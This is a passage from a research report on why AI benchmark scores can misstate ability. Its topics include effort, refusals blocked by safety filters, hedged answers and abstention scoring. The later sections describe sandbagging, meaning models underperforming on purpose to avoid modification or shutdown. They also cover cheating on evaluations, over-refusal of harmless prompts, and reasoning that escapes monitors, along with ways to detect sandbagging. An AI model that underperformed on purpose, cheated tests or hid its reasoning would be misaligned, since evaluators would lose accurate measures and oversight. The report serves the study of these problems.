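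If low effort causes the gap, encouragement should narrow it. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the information-gathering task when the team told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. The differences were clearest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model was still far below its estimated full-use score. The effect of encouragement fits the incentive experiments, in which a plain instruction to try hard worked better than a promised reward. A more specific instruction, such as to measure every block ten times, would be a better test. If that closed the gap, it would show that the model had the ability and had been stopping too early.

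A model may also stop early because developers trained it to keep answers short and finish promptly. Everitt and colleagues compare this with how people and animals balance a task against saving energy. Such a model is less directed towards the goal in the prompt, but it may be doing what its training rewarded.

The eight models are now old, and none was a reasoning model. The team tried some reasoning models but left them out because they kept making up the software's replies instead of waiting for them. The results are therefore a poor guide to how fully current models use their abilities.

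### Shorter reasoning on harder puzzles

The Apple study of reasoning models raised a similar question about effort. Its models wrote less working as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues measure reasoning effort by the number of tokens in the working, and see the drop as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

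Shorter written reasoning may not mean less effort. Lawsen points out that on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles, models often skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the final list of moves. A model that has already learned the method may have little to work out, so its reasoning can get shorter even when the answer is longer.

Lawsen first estimated the effect of output limits by assuming that models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step. A 64,000-token allowance would then run out at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Commenters objected that models don't do this, and the corrected limit was twelve or thirteen disks. Lawsen then argued that the models were choosing to stop, as the one in the replication had done to avoid a long answer.

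In a revised version of the study, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models usually make a wrong move long before the end. With ten disks, the first error typically comes around move 100 of 1,023, and with eight disks around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that stops early, like Model B, leaves only correct moves, so these errors look more like Model A's. But the team analysed only responses in the requested format, which may have excluded some of the shortened answers that Lawsen had in mind.

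An early error doesn't show that the model misunderstands the puzzle either. A model with a 1% chance of error on each move will make its first error at move 100 on average. But a constant error rate can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks, after getting through more than 100 moves with ten. The model may have taken less care with the larger puzzle, or each move may have been harder because there were more disks to track.

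The team also tested whether the models failed because software picks their tokens partly at random. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles with the usual randomness, but none when it always used its most probable token. Random choice is therefore not the cause, although a model can still err by giving the wrong token the highest probability.

The other puzzles provide stronger evidence of inability, though some River Crossing items had no solution. After critics pointed this out, the team dropped all items with six or more pairs. Most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and some went wrong as early as the fourth move. An answer that short can't exceed an output limit and is hardly tedious to write.

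In Checker Jumping, where the solver swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping, the team gave the models a solution procedure and saw no real improvement. But the procedure was a trial-and-error search, so following it could take many more steps than the solution itself. This result is therefore weaker evidence about whether models can carry out a known solution than the similar result for the Tower of Hanoi, where the procedure leads directly to the answer.

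Lawsen also objected to how the study tested Blocks World, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the checking program accepted any valid one. Models that followed the instruction were attempting a much harder problem than the one the team scored. The revised study's prompt no longer asks for the shortest solution.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later asked models for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, and success still fell. This is evidence against the claim that long answers were the main problem. Shojaee's team gave Claude and DeepSeek models several tries at each puzzle and counted it as solved if any try succeeded, but the models still failed the hardest puzzles.

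These tests don't settle why the models wrote less working, or whether writing more would have helped. The method of Everitt and colleagues could help show how much of the failure comes from unused ability. A tester could show a model many positions from the ten-disk puzzle and ask only for the next move each time. If the model chose correctly with a probability of 0.999, and its errors were independent, it should complete all 1,023 moves about 36 per cent of the time. A model with that ability would almost never fail 25 full puzzles in a row, so 25 failures would be strong evidence that it was not using its ability on the full puzzle. With a probability of 0.99 per move, it would almost always fail the full puzzle anyway, and there would be no need to suppose it was holding back.

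### Reasoning effort as a setting

Users can now choose how much effort many reasoning models put in. The Apple team, for example, tested o3-mini at medium and high settings. Reinforcement learning makes a model write longer working if that leads to more correct answers, and developers can counteract this by penalising length. They can also train a model to write more or less depending on a label in its instructions, or use software to cut off its working after a set number of tokens.

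More effort usually costs more because developers charge by the token. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move, the full ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution would cost about 41 cents, and the twenty-disk solution about $420. Few customers would want a model to write that out unless they had clearly asked for it. A tendency to be brief can therefore make commercial sense even when it lowers a model's test score.

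Paying more doesn't always buy more effort. For example, customers can pay double to make Fable 5.2 run 2.5 times as fast. Setting names are also a poor guide to how much work a model does. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 77 cents a task on "Medium" and 85 cents on "High", at promotional prices. These labels appear to refer to reasoning effort, and if they do, the higher setting adds only about a tenth to the cost.

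Testers can't compare the effort of different models by how long they take, either. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes a task in simulations. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent, taking roughly 75 minutes. Astra may need less time to do the same work, so its shorter time is not evidence that it uses less of its ability.

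When a tester limits a model's computation by choosing a low setting, that limit is an auxiliary factor, and a poor score doesn't show unwillingness. Unwillingness is a better explanation if the model has a high setting and plenty of tokens left but still stops before finishing. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless they know the setting. How much a higher setting improves a score varies from task to task.

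### First attempts at real work

In the block and puzzle tests, a program can check the result, and the model can often identify what a complete answer would look like. Much professional work can't be checked this way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although they are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

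In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. This could be low effort, like measuring each block once and starting to build, though a first attempt is sometimes good enough. In an earlier round of the same project, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. But models also stop after one try when the result needs more work.

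Poor judgment would explain this just as well. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that rates its first draft as the best has no reason to revise it, however motivated it is.

Two examples from the earlier round also suggest poor judgment. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style, but it produced a chart cluttered with information, while a human designer made a simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, mistaking a limit on output for a limit on ability, much as Lawsen accused the Apple team of doing. More work on the same experiment would not have helped unless Astra had recognised the mistake.

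Models can also fail after doing a lot of work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best results achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's gains. This suggests that lack of effort alone doesn't explain the failure, though an agent can run expensive experiments and still put little work into choosing which ideas to test.

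A tester could separate effort from judgment by asking for several drafts, much as the block-stacking study tested a model's ability to list possible divisions separately from its ability to pick the best one. Suppose a model writes five drafts of a report and graders give the first one 60 per cent. The model then picks the draft it considers best, which gets 62 per cent, while an expert picks one that gets 75 per cent. Writing and comparing more drafts would have gained the model only 2 points, and it missed the other 13 because of poor judgment. If the model had picked the same draft as the expert, it would have had the judgment to gain all 15 points, and stopping at the first draft would be a sign of low effort.

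## Refusals, hedged answers and abstentions scored as failures

Language models sometimes refuse a question, hedge or say that they don't know, and many scoring scripts have no category for these replies. On a multiple-choice test, the script searches the reply for a letter and compares it with the answer key. If it finds no letter, it records a zero, the same as for a wrong answer.

### How training produces refusals and caution

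Instruction training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it more likely to refuse requests that resemble them. The resemblance can be as slight as a sensitive word in a harmless sentence. Meta's Llama-3-8B refused to help create a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. It also refused to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, because its reply might seem discriminatory.

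*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports refusal rates for 21 open-weight models. On OR-Bench, a benchmark with many harmless prompts that look harmful, the models refused between 0.26 and 40.70 per cent of the harmless ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12 per cent, compared with 4.22 per cent on a second benchmark and 2.80 per cent on a third made from Wikipedia text. A refusal rate from OR-Bench therefore probably overstates how often a model would refuse ordinary test questions.

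Models that refused more harmless prompts were not reliably safer. Across the 21 models, the correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones was almost zero (−0.03). Airavata-7B, which had the highest refusal rate, still produced harmful content for 11.70 per cent of the toxic prompts. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, even across sizes and generations. Hasan and Biswas therefore think training after pretraining matters more than a model's size or design. However, with so few generations per family, the difference between families was not statistically significant.

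Developers also train models not to state things they can't support. This training should reduce invented facts, but it can teach a model to call a question unclear when people would answer it. Some answers are missing because a separate filter blocks the question before the model can respond.

### How the treatment of refusals changes a score

Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and refuses the other 40. Its score is 45 per cent if the tester counts refusals as errors, but 75 per cent (45 out of 60) if the tester leaves out the refused questions.

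To measure ability, a tester needs to know how many of the 100 questions the model would have got right if it had attempted them all. The figure is 45 per cent if it would have failed all 40 refused questions, and 85 per cent if it would have got them all right. The tester can't narrow this range using the answers the model gave. If each question has four options, though, blind guessing on the refused questions would add about 10 right answers, so a figure below 55 per cent is unlikely.

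The figure of 75 per cent is correct only if the model would have got 30 of the 40 refused questions right, the same proportion as among those it answered. There is often no reason to expect this, because animals may skip the trials they find hard, and models' refusals sometimes follow their preferences.

The choice can also change which of two models looks better. A second model that answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right scores higher than the first if the tester counts refusals as errors, but lower if the tester excludes them.

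### Blocked questions in tests of Claude Fable 5

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's filters affected tests of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. The filters checked each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models, and flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. For those prompts, testers using Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had chosen to have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead.

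The testing company Vals AI used this option because refusals were so common on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to its *Claude Fable 5*. It then published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18 per cent with Opus's help to 55.56 per cent without it, and its rank fell from second to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the difference was only 0.22 points.

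The two GPQA scores show roughly how well Fable 5 did on the questions that reached it. The 37.62-point gap between them comes from questions that Opus got right after a filter had blocked them. The filters must have blocked at least 37.62 per cent of the questions, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.38 per cent. Since it got 55.56 per cent of the whole test right, its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 89 per cent. The blocked questions don't seem to have been especially hard, because Opus got at least 84 per cent of them right.

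The higher published score mixes the answers of two models, and the lower one mostly reflects the filters, so neither measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science. The lower score is still useful to a customer who wants to know what Fable 5 itself will answer.

The filters also blocked schoolwork. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unnamed author put 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them, while the filters blocked 43 of Fable 5's:

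| Subject | Blocked questions, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. A script that counted blocked questions as errors would have given Fable 5 a zero in high-school biology but possibly a few points in virology. The study is small and tested the filters at only one point in time, and Anthropic can adjust them at any time.

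Anthropic expected such mistakes. It explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it accepted many wrongly blocked questions because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. The model itself seems much less cautious than its filters. In Anthropic's own tests on topics covered by its usage policy, the model very rarely refused harmless prompts.

Blocked questions were still common in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that older models had to help with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of working at a computer's command line. Counting those 23 as failures lowered the score from 85.02 to 79.03 per cent. That drop equals 16 tasks, so 7 of the 23 had already failed even with help.

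### Recording refusals separately

A tester can avoid some of this confusion by reporting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, but the software may make refusals hard to find. When Fable 5 ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a switch to Opus appeared only in a separate log, not in the answer. The organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found such switches in about 35 per cent of tasks. They reported a pass rate of 22.8 per cent for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6 per cent for tasks that Opus took over.

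Recording why a model didn't answer also helps. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer using retrieved documents, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort refusals into safety refusals, cases of insufficient information and a remainder. When the researchers read the remainder, most looked like safety refusals. In one, Phi-4 wrote that nobody should rely on it for information about elections and recommended official sources. Such a reply is hard to classify because it could reflect either a rule against the topic or doubt about the facts.

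Models that grade answers can refuse too. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares how often models refuse harmful requests in English and in Somali, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. The grader declined to judge 34 of 800 responses, so the researchers had to label those by hand. These responses triggered the grader's own safety training and are unlikely to be typical, so dropping them would probably have made the sample less representative.

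On a safety test, a refusal can be the correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score, though it would score zero on a test of knowledge.

### GPT-4 and the test of social blunders

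A hedged answer can hide an ability just as a refusal can. The best-known example comes from *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, the researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B a set of tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and feel. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test for comparison.

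GPT-4 did as well as people or better on every test except one, recognising a *faux pas*, or social blunder. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The first two questions are whether anyone said something they shouldn't have and what it was, and another checks that the reader has followed the story. The last question, which determined the score, is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer to this question is no in every story.

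GPT-4 scored well below people, and GPT-3.5 failed almost every story. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, beat people and was perfect in all but one of its 15 chats. But the GPT models wrongly said that the speaker had known in only 2 of 349 responses. In nearly all their errors, they said that the story didn't contain enough information to tell.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for the failure. The models might be unable to work out what the speaker knew. They might think of the right answer but find the alternatives equally plausible. Or they might recognise the right answer as the most likely one and still avoid committing to it, which the team called *hyperconservatism*.

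To separate these explanations, the team asked the models whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. With this wording, GPT-4 got every story right. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it needed a further prompt on about 3 per cent of items and still missed the blunder on about 9 per cent. A model that could not work out what the speaker knew, or that found both answers equally plausible, should not have done this well.

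Every story contained a blunder, so a model could also get a perfect score by always saying the speaker didn't know, without understanding anything. The team therefore wrote six new stories in three versions each. The speaker's remark suggested ignorance in one version, knowledge in another, and neither in the third.

LLaMA2-70B failed this control. It gave much the same answers to the neutral stories as to those in which the speaker evidently knew, and for every story it answered that someone had said something offensive. Its earlier success probably came mostly from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know. Both GPT models changed their answers in the right direction, as people did.

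GPT-4 remained cautious even when asked only what was more likely. It gave an uncertain answer in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral stories, compared with 28 of 303 for people. Uncertainty is a reasonable answer to those stories, but GPT-4 was also uncertain in 17 of 90 responses to the stories in which the remark implied that the speaker knew, while people were never uncertain about those.

These results are good evidence that GPT-4 could make the inference and that the original question didn't bring it out. They are weaker evidence about the cause. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training to discourage made-up facts left the model reluctant to go beyond the text, but they could not compare GPT-4 with a version that lacked this training. The scoring is also open to question. The story never states what Lisa knew, so "unclear" is wrong only by the standard of how people normally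 read such a story.

A later study, *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, found that ChatGPT-4 was about as accurate as typically developing people on another theory-of-mind test. Neither study tested a model newer than GPT-4, so they don't show whether current models would hedge about Lisa's curtains. More recent evidence about caution comes from tests of factual knowledge.

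### When it pays to say "I don't know"

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for his birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such guesses persist because of how researchers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth could give some, but might still score a fair answer with invented details higher than an admission of ignorance.

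Kalai and colleagues propose that testers penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the prompt. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent confident should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70 per cent it should abstain, because it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points. (The article gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make answering pay from a confidence of two-thirds.)

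If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, the model has to decide how cautious to be, and its score depends on its willingness to guess as well as on its knowledge. Suppose two models have the same knowledge. On a 100-question test, each is certain of 50 answers and has a 40 per cent chance of being right on each of the others. One guesses whenever it is unsure and gets about 70 right and 30 wrong, while the other abstains and gets 50 right and none wrong.

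With no penalty for wrong answers, the first model scores 70 points and the second scores 50. If each wrong answer loses one point, the first scores 40 and the second still scores 50. Neither gap reflects a difference in knowledge. If the prompt states the scoring rule and both models follow it, they get the same score, about 70 without the penalty and 50 with it.

Models don't always follow such a rule closely. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that Google's Gemma 27B tends to answer whenever its confidence is above about 39 per cent if the prompt states no threshold. On a test with an unstated threshold of 75 per cent, this habit would lower its score, since each answer given at 50 per cent confidence would lose a point on average. When the prompt did state a threshold, Gemma adjusted to it but gave its own confidence too little weight,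 so that a one-point rise in confidence offset only about two-thirds of a one-point rise in the threshold. Stating the penalty therefore makes a test fairer, but the score still partly depends on how well the model applies the rule.

Recent models from one developer also differ in how often they guess. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted an answer to 72.6 per cent of the factual questions it failed to get right, compared with 63.6 per cent for Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The two models were level on an index that takes wrong answers into account. Anthropic similarly found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score after subtracting errors was slightly lower. A tester who counted only right answers would have concluded that Mythos 5.1 knew more, but much of the gain may have come from guessing.

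### Refusal and removed knowledge

A developer who doesn't want a model to help with hacking can train it to refuse or leave hacking material out of its training data. Rewording a request may get past a refusal, but it won't help if the model never learned the skill.

The Chinese company Moonshot took the second approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company removed security-related data, including reinforcement learning tasks, from two stages of training but kept general programming data. Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run arbitrary code.

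A version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version on 81 per cent. The share of failures doubled, but the model kept most of its ability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older Kimi K3 had managed only 33.3 per cent. Exploiting a flaw probably depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

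Lost knowledge is the natural explanation for the lower score, because the two versions reportedly differed in their training data. But a model trained on fewer security tasks might also be less likely to attempt them. Counting the refusals among the failed tasks would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model failed all 41 tasks on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded on 20 on average. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to exploit software. Its score of zero is therefore unlikely to be due to refusal and more likely to be due to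 inability.

The testers had switched off the safeguards around the American models in the comparison. If they had left the safeguards on and counted blocked tasks as failures, models that can break into V8 might also have scored close to zero.

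## Deliberate underperformance and how it is detected

Kimi K3 apparently attempted the tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine and failed all 41. Nothing suggests that it was sandbagging, but a sandbagging model could leave the same record by attempting every task and failing on purpose, as Model D did on the Tower of Hanoi. To establish that a model is sandbagging, a tester has to show both that it has the ability and that its failure serves some aim, such as avoiding being withdrawn from use. Detecting sandbagging matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because a falsely low score could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

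### Instructed, trained and self-initiated sandbagging

The simplest way to make a model sandbag is to tell it to. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models of the time could follow an instruction to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while doing as well as usual on others. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a later experiment in which researchers gave models target scores to hit on the MMLU benchmark. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions underperformed more readily, which is unsurprising because hitting a low target on request requires following instructions. These experiments show that models can sandbag, but provide little evidence about whether they would do so unasked.

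Researchers can also train a model to underperform. A password-locked model shows an ability only when its prompt contains a password, so researchers who know the password can measure what the model can really do. Developers might accidentally train a model to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that training meant to remove a dangerous ability may only suppress it, and that training a model not to refuse may teach it to do badly instead of declining.

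*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) calls both of these developer-induced sandbagging and contrasts them with model-initiated sandbagging, which arises from what the model itself has learned to pursue. The evidence for model-initiated sandbagging is thin. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues reported that some models underperformed in controlled scenarios without an explicit instruction to do so, but the scenarios made it clear that a low score would be useful. The prompt in *Propensities Please* (2026) includes a goal of helping as many users as possible, a warning that developers will modify any version that scores too high, and the conclusion that the model should underperform. A model that then underperforms may be acting on the motive or just following the instruction.

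In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025), Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues worked out when a perfectly rational agent would sandbag. In their model, the agent earns points for dangerous answers during a test of T rounds. If its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down and it loses all its points. Otherwise, it gets T′ more rounds without supervision.

In one version, the test lasts 50 rounds, the limit is 200 points, and the most dangerous option earns an average of 78.4 points a round. The agent can keep fewer than 200 points from the test, but if it survives for another 100 rounds, it can expect 7,840 more (100 × 78.4), so its best policy is to give mostly harmless answers until the test ends. When Dyer and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, the best policy was to choose the most dangerous option for the first five to ten rounds and then hold back, so the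 early scores would reveal the agent's ability. They also propose a statistical test that uses the sequence of scores to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence, but they tried it only in simulations.

An agent deliberately underperforms on a test if it knows the rules, can plan and values what comes after the test. It is unclear whether any language model meets the last condition. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, for instance, did not write better to bring about outcomes they preferred.

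### Searches for unprompted sandbagging

*White Box Control at UK AISI*, by Bloom and Cooney, describes a search for sandbagging in the UK AI Security Institute's own test records. The institute's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 read 2,700 transcripts of AI agents taking its tests between January and March 2025. The model flagged 12 as possible sandbagging. The researchers read those 12 and concluded that all were false alarms.

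To find out how much Claude would miss, the team gave it about 100 transcripts from models they had told to refuse, to notice the test or to underperform. Claude caught 84 per cent of the sandbagging. If it did equally well on the real transcripts, finding no cases in 2,700 would suggest that sandbagging occurred in fewer than about 1 in 750 transcripts. However, the team had told the underperforming models to leave notes about what they were doing, so the estimate covers only sandbagging that a model describes in writing.

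UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) stated that some models can sandbag when prompted, but that researchers had not yet detected any doing so unprompted during evaluations. It added that models might be sandbagging in ways AISI's monitors could not detect. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested for a related behaviour, whether models working as coding assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no cases in four leading models, although two Claude models often refused to take part. When asked, those two models could also distinguish the tests from real use, so their behaviour in the tests is weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

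UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Unlike deliberate underperformance, cheating pushes scores up, because a model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have an ability it lacks.

Searching old transcripts is also becoming a less reliable guide to current models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, including the need to reason in writing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without written working GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this might also be able to decide to fail without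 leaving a record.

### Poorer answers for ill-intentioned users

Researchers have found one form of underperformance that occurs without special training or a prompt that gives the model a reason to fail. They took 494 requests from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical questions, and wrote two versions of each. In both versions of one request, a user asks the same medical question about a husband who has suddenly started slurring his words. The user noticed the slurring while sorting receipts for a charity drive in one version, and while sorting fake receipts that cover up stolen donations in the other.

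Models tended to give shorter answers that covered less to the users who seemed ill-intentioned, even after the researchers excluded refusals and answers that dwelt on ethics. These answers scored lower because HealthBench awards points for each useful thing an answer includes, but the advice in them was no less likely to be correct. In a similar experiment, models reviewing scientific literature cited fewer papers for such users, though this effect was less consistent.

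The effect mostly disappeared when a longer answer could not earn a higher score. Models answered multiple-choice questions correctly about as often for supposed terrorists as for other users, except that two Llama models more often gave the supposed terrorists answers in the wrong format. Code that models wrote for ill-intentioned users also worked about as well as code they wrote for others, but that experiment was small.

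This resembles sandbagging because the models gave less than they could without openly refusing, but nothing shows that they were trying to mislead a tester. Training a model to avoid helping with harm could make it less forthcoming with a thief, just as it may have weakened the grant abstracts that Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote when a harmful outcome was at stake. The effects were also small, and the researchers could not exclude every other difference between the two versions. *Unwillingness* is the better label unless someone finds that the models hold back to achieve something. As with other auxiliary factors, a detail about the user can lower a score without any change in the model's medical knowledge.

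### Scoring below chance

Clinicians have long had to identify patients who feign memory loss or other impairments. One method is to ask a series of questions with two possible answers each. A patient who has forgotten everything has to guess and should get about half right. Someone who gets far fewer right must have recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them.

Suppose there are 100 questions. The probability that a guesser gets 38 or fewer right is:

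P(X ≤ 38) = [C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 38)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0105

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k questions right. A score of 38 is good evidence of deliberate failure, because only about one guesser in a hundred would score 38 or lower. A score of 45 is not good evidence, because about 18 per cent of guessers would score 45 or lower.

A patient who scores above 38 may still be feigning impairment. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Below-Chance Blindness* that few people who feign score below chance, so clinicians combine several tests. Checking for below-chance scores rarely flags an honest patient, but it misses many who are feigning.

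Cacioli tried the method on three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then with an instruction to underperform deliberately. If every model were guessing, testing each of the 12 combinations of model and subject at a 1 per cent threshold would give an 11 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so Cacioli divided the threshold by 12.

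None of the 12 scores fell below chance (10 per cent); the lowest was 15.6 per cent, for Llama on law. When told to underperform, Qwen and Phi gave the same answer as before to most questions. When Cacioli instead asked them to pick the option least likely to be correct, their scores fell well below chance in nearly every subject, which shows that both models could avoid right answers.

The reasoning behind the test is also weaker when each question has ten options. A subject can reliably avoid the right answer to a two-option question only by knowing which one it is, but with ten options it needs to recognise just one that is clearly wrong. Qwen normally got 33.8 per cent of the physics questions right, but when asked for the least likely option it chose the right answer only 3.0 per cent of the time, so it avoided the right answer on many questions it could not have answered correctly.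 A score below chance on such a test shows that the model knows something relevant, but not that it could have got most of the questions right.

### A preference for certain positions

Llama followed the instruction to underperform by choosing options E and F for 58 per cent of its answers, whereas it normally spread them almost evenly over all ten options. When the right answer to a physics question was E, it scored 32.7 percentage points higher than it did when answering normally.

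The questions always listed their options in the same order, so E and F might have contained especially tempting wrong answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested this by moving every option along by one to nine places and wrapping those at the end round to the start. Llama picked E for 51.2 per cent of its answers in the original order and 49.9 per cent in the new one, so its preference stayed with the position rather than the content.

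Llama was still responding to the content of the options, however. In the new order, it was right 72.1 per cent of the time when the correct answer was at E. If it had chosen E regardless of content, it should have been right only about half the time. Individual answers also changed more than the totals suggest. Llama gave the same letter in both orders for 37.3 per cent of the questions. Cacioli had set a threshold of 50 per cent in advance to confirm that it was choosing by position, so the result was ambiguous.

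Cacioli suggests measuring how evenly a model spreads its answers. If pᵢ is the share of answers in position i, the normalised entropy for ten options is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀) / log 10

This measure equals 1 when the model uses all ten positions equally and 0 when it always uses the same one. Llama's value fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it underperformed. The check takes little compute and needs only the model's answers, but nobody knows how often other kinds of prompt would trigger it. The evidence also comes from only one small model, because Qwen and Phi again mostly did not follow the instruction to underperform.

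Models behave differently when given a different instruction. Bloom and Cooney report that one of their prompts made two other Llama models score well below chance on multiple-choice questions. Therefore, neither a normal score nor an even spread of answers can rule out sandbagging.

### Adding noise and reading internal activity

Other methods require access to the model's weights. In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed adding small random changes, or noise, to the weights. Noise usually makes a model worse, but it can raise a sandbagging model's score because it may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it does much damage to the ability. Testers measure the effect with an improvement ratio, the model's best accuracy at any noise level divided by its accuracy without noise.

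Taylor and colleagues tried this on two models that researchers had trained to sandbag. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. A score of 40 per cent would rise to about 44 per cent in the first case and 42 per cent in the second, a difference too small to separate them reliably. Even an honest model is likely to improve somewhat, because the ratio uses the best of several results and one of them may be high by luck. But accuracy typically about doubled in models that had only been told to sandbag.

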